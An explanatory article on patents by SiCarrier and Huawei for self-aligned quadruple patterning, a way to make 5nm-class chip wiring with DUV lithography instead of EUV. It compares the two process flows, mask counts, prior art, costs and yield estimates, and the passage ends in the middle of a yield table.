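# The SiCarrier and Huawei patents on quadruple patterning for 5nm-class chips without EUV lithography

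## The filings, and the limit they try to get round

To print a circuit, a lithography machine shines light through a mask, the plate carrying the pattern for one exposure, onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. Etching then carries the pattern into the material underneath. The light's wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. The finest method available to Chinese chipmakers is DUV immersion lithography, which uses deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The leading manufacturers also have EUV lithography, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls bar them from China.

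Two Chinese companies, the toolmaker SiCarrier and the telecoms and electronics group Huawei, have sought patents on ways to make very fine chip wiring with DUV alone. Both companies' methods start from self-aligned quadruple patterning, or SAQP, in which a factory prints one set of lines, then uses coating and etching to produce four times as many. Neither company invented SAQP. When the filings became news, the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips noted that the technique was popular in the 2010s, before EUV arrived.

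### What SiCarrier and Huawei filed

That news came on 22 March 2024 with Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Tests Brute-Force Method for Making More Advanced Chips* (2024), a Bloomberg report that the South African technology site TechCentral reprinted. Bloomberg described two documents. The first was a patent that SiCarrier obtained in late 2023, which combined DUV machines with SAQP to reach what Bloomberg called "certain technical thresholds" of 5nm chips. SiCarrier claimed that this avoided EUV and lowered manufacturing cost. The second was a Huawei application that the Chinese patent office released the same day as the report. Huawei's claim was more modest, at least in the part that Bloomberg quoted: "Adoption of this patent will increase the design freedom of circuit patterns." The 5nm target comes from SiCarrier's filing, though much of the later coverage conflated the two.

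SiCarrier's filing is numbered CN117080054. Chinese patent numbers end in A for a published application and B for a grant, and both versions of this one exist. Fred Chen, who writes a newsletter on lithography, works through the A document in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique* and notes that the method is not quite classical SAQP. Chen's later article, *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, cites the B document, which confirms the grant, though the grant date comes from Bloomberg. The filing date is less certain. Asia Times gave it as September 2021 and added that Naura, a larger Chinese toolmaker, was involved in the project at the time. It credited both details to Bloomberg, but neither appears in the text that TechCentral reprinted.

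Huawei's filing is CN117751427A, according to an anonymous commenter in Nenni's forum thread *Huawei Tests Brute-Force Method for Making More Advanced Chips*, on the industry site SemiWiki. The A at the end of the number fits Bloomberg's description of the filing as an application. The commenter also gave the Chinese title, which translates roughly as "Method for making a self-aligned quadruple-patterned semiconductor device, and semiconductor device", and attributed the filing to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary.

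Several outlets misreported who had applied or whether the patents had been granted. TechPowerUp's *Huawei and SMIC Prepare Quadruple Semiconductor Patterning for 5 nm Production* (2024) names SMIC, China's largest chip foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), as Huawei's co-applicant. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC and Huawei could use quadruple patterning for China-made 5nm chips* says the co-applicant is "presumably" SMIC. Bloomberg did not mention SMIC. The mistake is understandable, because SMIC makes Huawei's processors and would be the likely user of any such process. SMIC did file its own application for self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) later, in October 2024, which Chen discusses separately in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. Clarke, in *Huawei pursues quad patterning to make 5nm chips*, wrote that Huawei and SiCarrier had both been granted patents in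 late 2023, but Huawei's was still an application. Huawei also submitted a separate filing in June 2022, which concerns 2nm-class metal lines, according to Li in *Huawei patent reveals DUV method to replicate 2nm-class chipmaking without EUV*.

SiCarrier was little known at the time, and Bloomberg called it secretive. It is based in Shenzhen, has the city government's backing and works closely with Huawei. When Bloomberg's report came out, the Biden administration was already considering sanctions against SiCarrier. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist along with about 140 other Chinese tool companies, as Chen recounts. SiCarrier has since advertised its equipment as a way for China to reach 5nm, a claim Chen regards as promotion.

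Export controls explain why Chinese companies would use an old technique. Besides the ban on EUV, the Dutch government stopped licensing ASML's most advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and above, for China on 1 January 2024. Chinese firms could still buy the older NXT:1970 and NXT:1980, except for certain customers under sanctions. Asia Times counted Huawei and SMIC among these in April 2024. Those two could buy second-hand machines, and Chinese companies had stockpiled DUV machines in earlier years, according to Pan's report *Tech war* for the *South China Morning Post*.

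### What 193 nm light can print

The density of a set of lines is usually given as its pitch: the distance from one line to the same point on the next, so the width of a line plus the width of a gap. The smallest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. It cannot exceed 1 for a lens in air, but the water film in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the coating, mask design and illumination angle. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but only to 0.25. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early-2023 study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives this as the physical limit.

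The limit follows from diffraction. A mask of parallel lines splits the light into beams, which spread further apart as the lines get closer together. The lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams, because only their interference produces light and dark stripes on the wafer. The finest pitch is possible when the light arrives at a slant, so that one beam passes through one edge of the lens and its neighbour through the opposite edge. The smallest pitch is then wavelength / (2 × NA), and the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × wavelength / NA. At any finer pitch, the second beam misses the lens and the light reaching the wafer has no pattern.

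For DUV immersion, the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which gives a pitch of about 72 nm. Factories need some margin, so in practice the smallest pitch from a single exposure is about 76 nm.

The tightest metal wiring in the 5nm process of TSMC, the industry-leading Taiwanese foundry, has a pitch of 28 nm, which is far too small for a single DUV exposure to print. But a factory can print lines at a wider pitch and then divide it by two with self-aligned double patterning (SADP) or by four with SAQP. The table shows the k1 that a DUV immersion machine would need for the minimum metal pitch of three TSMC processes, based on SemiAnalysis's pitch figures. A k1 below 0.25 is impossible.

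| TSMC process | Minimum metal pitch | k1, printed directly | k1 with SADP | k1 with SAQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm | 64 nm | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 7nm | 40 nm | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 5nm | 28 nm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

At 7nm, halving the pitch once is barely enough. TSMC and Intel both made 7nm products without EUV, which TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* cites against the political belief that such chips require it. At 5nm, halving no longer works, because the factory would have to print lines at a pitch of 56 nm. Quartering works because the printed pitch is then 112 nm, which any immersion machine can manage. SemiAnalysis published this calculation a year before Bloomberg's report and concluded that a government wanting to keep China from 5nm would have to block immersion machines as well as EUV. Quartering can therefore produce parallel lines as dense as SiCarrier's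 target requires. The difficulty lies in turning those lines into a circuit at a tolerable cost.

A node name such as 7nm or 5nm identifies a generation of manufacturing process, not the size of any feature on the chip. Names also aren't comparable between companies. SMIC's N+3 process belongs to its 7nm class and has a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nm. Many cells in a recent Intel processor have a wider pitch of about 36 nm, even though Intel makes that chip on a process called 18A, a name that suggests 1.8 nm. This does not put SMIC ahead of Intel, because 18A supports a pitch of about 32 nm, and Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out that a proper comparison also needs the spacing of the transistor gates and the height of the standard circuit blocks. Pitch is still a better measure than the node name for a patterning patent, because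 the patterning has to produce that pitch. A commenter in Nenni's thread reports that SiCarrier's patent names 28 nm as its target.

### From one line to two, and from two to four

Printing one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps can double the density of lines, but the second exposure never lands exactly where it should. Any shift narrows the gap on one side of a line and widens it on the other. By SemiAnalysis's figures, ASML's best DUV machine of 2022 could align one layer to another to within 1.5 nm. Such alignment problems made self-aligned methods necessary at advanced nodes, according to Siemens' *Comparing multi-patterning at 5nm*. In these methods, the new lines grow on the sides of the old ones, so placing them doesn't require a second exposure.

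SADP has five steps. The dimensions here are an idealised example, chosen so that a second round will end at 28 nm.

1. Print the core. The factory prints lines at a pitch of 112 nm and etches them into a temporary layer, leaving ridges 42 nm wide with gaps of 70 nm. These ridges are the core, also known as the mandrel.
2. Deposit a film. A coating 14 nm thick covers everything evenly: the tops of the ridges, their sides and the floor between them.
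3. Etch it back. A plasma that cuts straight down clears the film from the tops and the floor. On the sides the film is much deeper in the direction of the etch, so upright strips survive there. These are the spacers.
4. Remove the core. A second chemistry dissolves the ridges and leaves the spacers standing. Where there was one ridge there are now two strips, each 14 nm wide, at a pitch of 56 nm.
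5. Transfer the pattern. The strips shield the layer beneath them while the factory etches the rest of it away.

Asia Times compares this to planting a new tree on either side of every old one and then felling the old ones.

SAQP repeats the procedure with the first spacers as the new core. The factory deposits another 14 nm film over the 14 nm strips, etches it back and removes the strips, leaving lines 14 nm wide at a pitch of 28 nm. The finest pitch that DUV can print in practice is 76 nm, which the two rounds reduce to 38 nm and then to 19 nm. That is the smallest pitch the method can reach, and it is well below what TSMC's 5nm process needs.

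Only the first step uses the lithography machine. *SAQP Eases Litho Resolution*, from the American toolmaker Applied Materials, defines the process as one lithography step and two spacer depositions. SemiAnalysis wrote that SAQP requires aligning four layers of lithography, which fits repeated printing better than spacers. Deposition and etching tools do most of the extra work, and Citigroup analysts quoted by Bloomberg expected Chinese reliance on SAQP to raise demand for etching machines. This may be partly why a toolmaker such as SiCarrier took an interest.

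*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a complete laboratory run of the method, used to make fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that form the channels of modern transistors. The researchers used a DUV immersion machine to print lines at a pitch of 90 nm, which two rounds of spacers would reduce to 22.5 nm. They made the spacers from silicon dioxide, grown by atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film almost one layer of atoms at a time. They removed the first core with an oxygen plasma and the second with a chlorine plasma. The finished fins were 7 nm wide at the top, and their width varied by only 0.6 nm (three standard deviations).

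Film thickness sets the width of each line, so the final lines are more uniform than the printed ones. In the same run, the variation in line width fell from 4.2 nm after printing to about 1.2 nm after SAQP. Edge roughness improved much less, from 2.9 to 2.2 nm, because a spacer has a uniform thickness but follows every bend in the wall of the core. Both edges of the line therefore bend together, making it wavy.

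The process controls the widths of the gaps less well than those of the lines. In the 28 nm example, if the printed core is 44 nm wide instead of 42 nm, all the final lines are still 14 nm wide. But the gap where the core stood grows to 16 nm, and the gap on the far side of the neighbouring pair of lines shrinks to 12 nm. Engineers call this unevenness pitch walking. The laboratory run kept it to 0.5 nm on average.

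### Why the lines still need cutting

SAQP produces parallel lines, but a chip needs separate wires of different lengths that start and stop where the design requires. The film coats the ends of each core as well as its sides, so every spacer forms a closed loop, and two wires made from one loop would be short-circuited at both ends. The factory therefore needs a cut mask to remove pieces of line and a block mask to protect places where no wire should form.

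Fins are relatively easy to pattern because designers want large areas of identical ones. SMIC has experience making fins with SAQP. Its engineers Zhao, Ke and colleagues wrote in *Improved Iso-Dense Etch Bias Loading through Etch Process* (2022) that SAQP was widely used for fins, but that even there, cutting away the surplus fins was the major challenge. Metal wiring is harder because it has breaks at irregular places, often close together.

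Spacers don't help with the cuts, which the factory has to print with ordinary lithography and align to existing lines. With 14 nm lines and 14 nm gaps, an opening 28 nm wide, centred on its line, can shift by at most 7 nm before it damages the next line or leaves part of its own uncut. If two neighbouring lines need breaks at nearly the same place, the centres of the openings are about 28 nm apart, much closer than one DUV exposure can resolve. Manufacturers usually spread the cuts over several masks, each with its own exposure and alignment error. SiCarrier's process instead makes some of the cuts in the first set of spacers, before adding the second set.

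## How the two patented processes work

Both processes are called self-aligned quadruple patterning, but neither follows the classical method. SiCarrier still forms fine lines from a single printed pattern, but it keeps the first spacers in place and cuts them midway through the process. Huawei prints four sets of lines with four masks and uses spacers to keep them apart. SiCarrier's process therefore needs far fewer masks than Huawei's, but it holds designers to a stricter layout.

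### SiCarrier's flow

Chen identified the following sequence in SiCarrier's published application, CN117080054A. The dimensions illustrate a 28 nm pitch and do not come from the patent.

1. Print the core. The first mask defines ridges 42 nm wide, one every 112 nm.
2. Form the first spacers. The factory deposits a 14 nm film and etches it back, which leaves an upright strip on each side of every ridge.
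3. Remove the core. The strips remain, with 42 nm of empty space between one and the next.
4. Cut the strips. A second mask exposes the places where a wire should end, and an etch removes the strip there. These cuts also open the closed loops that form around the ends of the ridges.
5. Deposit the second spacers. Another 14 nm film coats both sides of every strip and narrows each 42 nm space to a trench 14 nm wide.
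6. Fill the trenches with a different material.
7. Block the fill. A third mask marks the places where the fill should not become a wire.
8. Carry out the final etch, which transfers the pattern to the layer below.

Each 112 nm repeat now contains two strips, two filled trenches and four walls of second film, all 14 nm wide. The strips and filled trenches mark where the wires will go, and the film marks the insulation between them. That makes four wires per repeat, at a pitch of 28 nm. The materials in this pattern are temporary. To make the wires themselves, the factory normally cuts new trenches into an insulating layer at the marked positions and fills them with metal.

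Classical SAQP differs from step 4 onwards. The factory leaves the first spacers uncut and deposits the second film. It etches that film back, removes the first spacers and keeps only the second ones, so every line comes from the same film. It makes the cuts only after all the lines have formed. A commenter in Nenni's thread therefore described SiCarrier's flow as double patterning and a cut, followed by double patterning and another cut.

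The change also makes pitch walking affect the wires instead of the gaps between them. If the printed core is 2 nm too wide, the insulating strips stay 14 nm wide, but the filled trenches are 16 nm wide where the core stood and 12 nm wide on the other side of each strip. Neighboring wires then differ in width, and so in electrical resistance.

### Why two materials make the cuts easier

Edge placement error is the distance between where a feature's edge should be and where it ends up. Cutting finished SAQP lines at a 28 nm pitch leaves only 7 nm of room for this error.

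When SiCarrier makes its first cuts, only the strips exist, and the nearest other strip is 42 nm away. An opening can therefore be 56 nm wide and drift by 21 nm before it causes damage. The tolerance is three times as large, and the wider opening is easier to print.

By the time the factory uses the third mask, only 14 nm of film separates each strip from the filled trench beside it. A 56 nm opening over one filled trench now overlaps the strips on both sides. The overlap is harmless because the strips and the fill are different materials, and the factory can choose an etch that removes one but not the other. The only neighbour at risk is the next filled trench, which is again 42 nm away, so the margin stays at 21 nm.

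The commenter who identified Huawei's filing in Nenni's thread thought this mattered more than multiplying lines. They considered dividing a pitch by two or four routine, and thought the hard part was making cuts and vias (the vertical connections between wiring layers) 12 to 16 nm across without hitting the wrong wire.

### The layout rules behind a count of three

SiCarrier uses three masks, one for the core and one for the breaks in each of the two sets of wires. One mask per set is enough only if designers accept limits on where wires may end. Chen manages with three masks by placing all the breaks at the crossing points of a diagonal grid. In that example, the wires run horizontally at a pitch of 28 nm, and vertical lines cross them every 56 nm, about the spacing of transistor gates in a 5nm process.

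A diagonal grid allows breaks at only every other crossing. The permitted positions are 112 nm apart along each wire and shift by 56 nm from one wire to the next. Because neighbouring wires alternate between strips and filled trenches, each cut mask cuts only every second wire, and on those wires the positions line up in columns 112 nm apart. One exposure can easily print columns at that spacing. If two breaks fall in the same column on successive wires of one material, a single tall opening can make both, since it does not cut the wire between them.

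Without the diagonal rule, the columns would be 56 nm apart. This is below the roughly 76 nm minimum that DUV can print in one exposure, so each set of wires would need two cut masks, raising the total from three masks to five. The commenter in Nenni's thread who described the flow as two rounds of double patterning had expected two exposures per cut and wondered whether SiCarrier could manage with one. Chen uses the diagonal grid to make one exposure per cut possible.

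The layer above has to fit the same grid. In Chen's example, that layer has vertical wires at a pitch of 56 nm, which the factory can make with ordinary double patterning and two cut masks. SiCarrier's patent also covers layers in which line widths or gaps vary. For these layers too, three masks are enough only if the breaks are far enough apart. Adding wide lines, such as those that carry power, can raise the number of masks to four.

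Chipmakers have traditionally used SAQP for patterns that run in one direction, such as transistor fins, but Chen later argued that SiCarrier's flow could also make wires with bends. The core then has to follow the path of an actual wire. The strips around it form a second set of wires, and the fill outside the strips forms a third. For a C-shaped wire, Chen puts the minimum distance between the two arms at 3.5 times the pitch, or 98 nm at a pitch of 28 nm. The corners of the printed core must also stay reasonably sharp. Adjusting the shapes on the mask may achieve this, but closely packed groups of wires may need a second exposure for the core, which again brings the total to four masks.

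### Huawei's flow

Huawei's application, CN117751427A, has "self-aligned quadruple-patterned" in its title, but Fred Chen reads the process as two rounds of a different technique, self-aligned litho-etch-litho-etch (SALELE). SALELE uses two masks to print two sets of lines and spacers to keep the sets apart.

In one round, the factory uses a first mask to etch trenches into a temporary layer, then coats the trench walls with spacers. It uses a second mask to expose the temporary layer between the trenches, then etches away the exposed material but not the spacers. Each new trench is therefore one spacer thickness away from its neighbour, even if the second mask is slightly misaligned. The factory transfers both sets of trenches to the insulating layer below and fills them with metal.

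In *Fabrication Methods of Semiconductor Structures* (2026), the US version of its later patent application, SMIC explains why chipmakers like the method. Atomic layer deposition makes spacers of very even thickness, so the gap between neighbouring wires stays the same and the insulation is less likely to break down. The cuts for one set of wires don't interfere with those for the other, which allows very small gaps between the ends of wires. However, the method limits how densely wires can be packed. SMIC puts the finest pitch from one DUV exposure at about 80 nm, so two exposures reach only 38 to 40 nm.

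Two rounds give four sets of lines. At a final pitch of 28 nm, each mask prints only every fourth wire, at a pitch of 112 nm, which is as easy to print as SiCarrier's core. The process needs one mask for each set and up to one more for its cuts, so up to eight in all. The commenter in Nenni's thread who attributed the filing to HiSilicon similarly estimated seven or eight masks and predicted a yield close to zero, but gave no data.

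| | SiCarrier | Huawei, as Chen reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Masks that define lines | 1 | 4 |
| Masks for cuts and blocks | 2 if breaks follow the grid | up to 4 |
| Usual total for one layer | 3, or 4 with wide lines | up to 8 |
| Main control over wire width | film thickness and core width | the pattern on each mask |
| Unwanted wires | form anyway and need removing | can stay off the masks |

Huawei's process uses eight masks and SiCarrier's uses three, partly because SiCarrier's layout rules are stricter. If SiCarrier's process had to allow breaks at every crossing, it would need five masks. That would still be three fewer than Huawei's, because Huawei uses four masks to draw lines that SiCarrier derives from one.

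Huawei's filing gives design freedom as its aim. SMIC's *Fabrication Methods of Semiconductor Structures* describes three ways SAQP limits that freedom in metal wiring. The width of the lines is more or less fixed, the lines are hard to match to the usual wiring of SRAM (the fast memory that takes up much of a processor), and the process fills every available track with metal, whether or not the circuit needs a wire there. Surplus metal close to a live wire adds capacitance, so the circuit has to move more charge for each signal, which takes more time and energy. Removing the surplus usually takes another mask.

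Huawei's process uses a separate mask for each set of lines, so a designer doesn't have to start from a full field of identical lines and can widen a wire or leave it out. The spacers still fix the gap between adjacent wires.

EUV would not reduce all of this to a single exposure. A 28 nm pitch is difficult for today's EUV machines too. Chen compares SiCarrier's three DUV masks with an EUV version of SALELE that also needs cuts, and gives SiCarrier's approach the advantage.

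### SMIC's later answer: two methods on one layer

SMIC filed its application in China in October 2024, as CN121925109A. The US version, US20260114246, appeared in April 2026. SMIC's solution is to divide a layer of wiring into zones. In the dense zone, SAQP makes wires at a pitch of 24 to 38 nm. In the looser zone, SALELE makes wires at 38 to 200 nm. (Chen calls the looser method LELE, which normally means double printing without spacers, but SMIC's own text specifies SALELE.)

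A companion application, *Methods of Forming Semiconductor Structures* (2026), gives processor and graphics cores as examples of what goes in the dense zone, and SRAM and input/output circuits as examples for the looser zone. Some of the input/output circuits run at 1.2 or 1.8 volts instead of about 0.75. Putting SRAM in the looser zone sacrifices much density, because the memory wiring can then be no finer than double patterning allows. Chen therefore reads the application as a choice of flexibility over density.

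One might expect the looser zone to add two masks. SMIC avoids this by making most of the masks serve both zones:

- Mask 1 prints the core for the dense zone.
- Mask 2 defines one set of trenches in the looser zone.
- Mask 3 defines the other set there and also removes surplus wires from the dense zone.
- Mask 4 makes cuts in both zones.
- Mask 5 adds blocks in both zones.

The factory uses the third mask to control which parts of a temporary layer receive ions, such as boron or carbon. The treated parts resist the solution that later dissolves the rest, and no trench or wire forms where they remain. In the dense zone, the mask has openings where unneeded wires would otherwise form. In the looser zone, it covers the places where the second set of trenches will go, so the ions treat only the material around them.

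By Chen's count, the dense zone would need up to five masks even on its own, so the looser zone adds process steps but no masks. The wires in the dense zone come from the first spacers and the gaps between the second spacers, as in SiCarrier's process. According to SMIC's claims, after the factory cuts a line, the next film coats both new ends until the coatings meet and close the break. Films 12 nm thick can close a break of up to 24 nm.

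Designers assemble processors from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows between two power lines. For SMIC's dense zone, Chen recommends an odd number of signal wires between the power lines to keep the masks and processing simple. With five signal wires and double-width power lines, a cell is 6.5 pitches high, or 156 nm at a pitch of 24 nm. TSMC's cells at 3nm and 2nm are in the same range. But cell height is only one part of density, and the looser zone would still limit the density of a chip made this way.

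### What was already known

Most of the techniques in the two patents are old. For classical SAQP, Chen cites US5328810A, an American patent from 1994. SALELE was also established before Huawei filed. SMIC lists two earlier patents on it, and a joint paper by Siemens and the Belgian research centre imec compares it with double and quadruple spacer patterning as options for 5nm. The chip designer Qualcomm had already applied in January 2017 for a patent on combining SAQP with cut masks, which it received in September 2019. *Modified self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) processes using cut pattern masks* (Song, Nallapati and Chidambaram, 2019) describes the method, which aims at smaller standard cells. The routing of bent wires also has a precedent in a 2016 conference paper that Chen cites.

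SiCarrier's process may be most similar to the one in US9679771B1, a patent Peking University obtained in 2017. According to a commenter in Nenni's thread, that patent covers SAQP with alternating materials and selective etching, the same remedy for edge placement error that SiCarrier uses. The commenter also alleged that Intel had used the method in its 10nm process without paying, and that the university was considering legal action. Another participant suggested that Intel might have regarded its own process as different. In a later thread, Nenni's *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans*, a commenter speculated that Huawei wanted SiCarrier's patent to get around the university's, but doubted that this would work.

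These claims were made on a forum, and no one in either thread cites a lawsuit, a licence or a ruling. The person defending the university's priority may not be neutral, since they also seem to work in the field: another participant looked forward to reading their conference papers. A US patent covers manufacture and sale in the United States and imports into it, so it could not by itself stop SMIC from using the process in a Chinese factory to make chips for the Chinese market.

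SiCarrier's grant shows that Chinese examiners accepted some part of the method as new. Huawei's application is weaker evidence of novelty, because patent offices routinely publish applications, usually 18 months after filing, whether or not an examiner has approved them. Neither company had to produce a working chip or report a yield. A patent has to describe a method well enough for a specialist to carry it out, and a method can meet that standard even if it ruins most of the wafers.

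A patent filing does not have to describe the version of a process that a factory would choose. For example, Chen outlines an alternative to SMIC's sequence that uses the same five masks but no ion implantation. A production engineer would have good reason to prefer this simpler version, but Chen says it would be too mundane to patent.

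## What the method costs in masks, money and yield

### How a 1 nm error spreads

In SiCarrier's process, the factory sets three dimensions directly: the width of the core, the thickness of the first film and the thickness of the second. The widths of the wires follow from these. Each 112 nm repeat contains four wires:

- Two are strips, each as wide as the first film is thick.
- One is the inner trench, where the core stood. Its width is that of the core minus two thicknesses of the second film.
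- One is the outer trench, between neighbouring cores, which gets whatever remains of the 112 nm.

With a 42 nm core and two 14 nm films, all four wires are 14 nm wide. If the first film is 15 nm thick instead, the strips are 15 nm wide. The inner trench is still 42 − 2 × 14 = 14 nm, but the outer trench shrinks to 112 − 42 − 2 × 15 − 2 × 14 = 12 nm. The table shows the result of this error and three others, in nanometres.

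| Error | Strip | Inner trench | Strip | Outer trench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Core 1 nm too wide | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| First film 1 nm too thick | 15 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Second film 1 nm too thick | 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 13 | 15 | 9 |

Every error affects the outer trench. A wire 12 nm wide has at least 17% more resistance than a 14 nm wire of the same height, so signals travel more slowly. A chip with such wires may work but miss its target for speed or power. Engineers call this parametric yield loss, to distinguish it from the loss of chips that fail outright.

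These errors are also hard to measure. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (Pflüger, Kline and colleagues, 2019) describes measurements of lines made with classical SAQP at a pitch of 32 nm. The wafer's makers had deliberately varied the focus and exposure, which produced six rows of samples with different amounts of pitch walking. The researchers measured the unevenness by scattering X-rays off the surface at a shallow angle, with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2 nm. Their line widths also differed by 2 nm from those in an earlier X-ray study of matching samples. The technique was experimental, and factories have others, but its uncertainty was about as large as the errors in the table. Pflüger and colleagues also warn that errors can grow in later steps. For example, if a factory uses the lines as a template for etching fins,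 small differences in spacing can cause large differences in depth.

### Misplaced cuts and extra steps

Several errors combine to put a cut in the wrong place. The 7 nm of room around a cut in finished SAQP lines is used up if the mask lands 4 nm off target, the opening is 4 nm too wide (2 nm on each side) and pitch walking has moved the next line 1 nm closer. Any further error damages the neighbouring wire or, on the other side, leaves the intended cut incomplete, so two wires stay joined.

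SiCarrier's two materials triple the margin for error in placing cuts. But the materials are temporary, so they don't help the factory land vias on the right wires later.

A misaligned mask can also change a wire's width. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) describes wires with a spacer on only one side, so the second mask defines the other edge. If that mask shifts, the wire becomes wider or narrower. This can happen where two standard cells meet, and designers can sometimes prevent it by flipping one of them so that a spacer falls at the boundary.

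Even perfectly aligned steps can leave particles, residues or scratches. Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023). If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 1,000, only 37% would survive. Another 100 steps of the same quality would reduce that to 33%. Real steps differ widely in risk, but the calculation shows why a factory needs extremely low defect rates before it can add many more steps.

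### Intel's 10nm process as a warning

Intel had already tried to make very dense wiring with DUV alone. It planned to ship its first 10nm processors in the second half of 2016, but in July 2015 it postponed them by a year because of difficulties with multi-patterning. In April 2018 it delayed volume production again, from late 2018 to 2019 (Shilov, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*, 2018).

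Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told financial analysts that the yield problems came from the lack of EUV and "the amount of multi-patterning and the effects of that on defects", according to DV Hardware. He also said some features needed four, five or even six exposures. SAQP needs only one exposure to make its lines, so those counts presumably include cuts or other forms of multi-patterning.

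Intel had also set an unusually hard target. The 10nm process was meant to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as the 14nm process, while the industry's usual gain was 1.5 to 2 times. Krzanich admitted that Intel "bit off a little too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. The title of Intel's conference paper on the process, which ALD Financials (2018) reproduced, lists SAQP alongside third-generation fin transistors, electrical contacts placed directly over the active part of the transistor gate, and cobalt in the lowest wiring.

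Tom's Hardware wrote in 2024 that SAQP was a major reason for the failure of Intel's first 10nm process. That is plausible, but in these remarks Krzanich blamed multi-patterning in general and did not separate the losses due to SAQP from those due to the other changes. When a rumour spread in 2018 that Intel had abandoned 10nm, Intel denied it and said that yields were improving on schedule, according to TOP500. In 2019, Pflüger and colleagues cited Intel's process as an example of SAQP in high-volume manufacturing. Intel therefore got SAQP to work, but about three years late, even though it could buy any equipment it wanted.

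### Whether DUV is cheaper than EUV

SiCarrier claims in its patent that the method lowers manufacturing cost by avoiding EUV. Chen makes a similar argument in *Extension of DUV Multipatterning Toward 3nm*, a SemiWiki article that uses relative cost estimates from a 2021 EUV workshop. By those estimates, patterning a layer with two DUV exposures costs much less than with one EUV exposure, and four DUV exposures cost less than two EUV exposures. Chen also cites a 2022 study in which two DUV exposures used half as much energy as one EUV exposure, and four used just under 85% as much.

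The comparison depends on how many EUV exposures a layer needs. Chen assumes two at the 3nm and 5nm nodes, because random variations in EUV exposure cause too many defects when lines are narrower than about 17 nm. Lines at a 28 nm pitch are 14 nm wide, which is below that limit. If a manufacturer can nevertheless print the layer with one EUV exposure, Chen's ranking is no longer evidence that four DUV exposures are cheaper.

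Cost estimates from 2021 may make EUV look more expensive than it is now. Patel and colleagues explain that the machine dominates the cost of lithography, so the cost per wafer depends on how many wafers it can process. The newest standard EUV machines cost more than $200 million each in 2023, but ASML has increased the power of the light source with each new model, which lets the machine expose wafers faster. Their study also supports Chen's broader point that more exposures can cost less. In its model, two exposures on a standard EUV machine were cheaper than one on ASML's newer high-NA machine, which has a larger lens aperture.

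The number of DUV masks also rises as the pitch shrinks. Chen expects breaks in a wire to be at least two pitches apart. At the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7nm process, that minimum is 80 nm. One DUV exposure can print breaks that far apart, so three masks are enough for a layer. At a 28 nm pitch, a layer needs five masks unless its breaks follow SiCarrier's diagonal grid.

SMIC's N+2 process is in the same 7nm class, so reaching SiCarrier's target without the grid would require roughly two more masks for each of its tightest layers. Huawei's process could add five masks. Chen also cites a 2023 conference paper in which Chinese researchers considered six masks for one layer at 5nm.

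Most other commentators expected the finished chips to cost more. TSMC uses EUV because it gives the highest yields and so the lowest cost per chip, according to the Bloomberg report that Nenni reposted. Clarke also called EUV the most cost-effective option at volume, despite the price of the machines. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, told Bloomberg in October 2023 that Huawei and SMIC could make 5nm chips with their existing DUV machines, but at very high cost. Asia Times reported Lin as saying that multiple patterning takes a long time and can lower yields if the exposures are inaccurate. Frank Rohmund, chief executive of the German optics company Zeiss, made much the same argument in 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*. Zeiss has a commercial interest in the question because it supplies the optics for ASML's EUV machines.

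These views can be compatible with Chen's, because a chip can be expensive to make even if a layer is cheap to pattern. Lithography is only part of a wafer's cost. SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling the lithography cost of a 14nm-class process would make each wafer only about 19% more expensive. Lithography's share is probably larger at 5nm, but low yield raises the cost per working chip of every processing step, including those unrelated to lithography.

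Spacers also shift spending from lithography to deposition, etching and inspection, so Citigroup's analysts expected more demand for etching machines. In a note that Bloomberg quoted in March 2024, they said two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, were looking into etching systems for 7nm and beyond. China can therefore buy some of the extra equipment at home, but not yet advanced lithography machines.

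A DUV machine that exposes one layer five times has less time for other wafers, and export controls make extra machines hard to get. Longer production time also means engineers learn from mistakes more slowly, because they may discover a problem only when they test the finished wafer.

### What outsiders estimated

SMIC had never disclosed its yields at 7nm or below when Asia Times reviewed the estimates in February 2024. The figures come from analysts, unnamed engineers and people in the supply chain. The *Financial Times* published one widely repeated set that month, and Tom's Hardware repeated it in *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. In mid-2025, LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* gave estimates from the consultant Sam Wang and from Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen.

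| Source | Date | 7nm-class | 5nm-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | February 2024 | yield under a third of TSMC's; prices 40–50% higher | prices 40–50% higher |
| Engineers cited by Asia Times | February 2024 | yield of 50% | yield of 30–40% |
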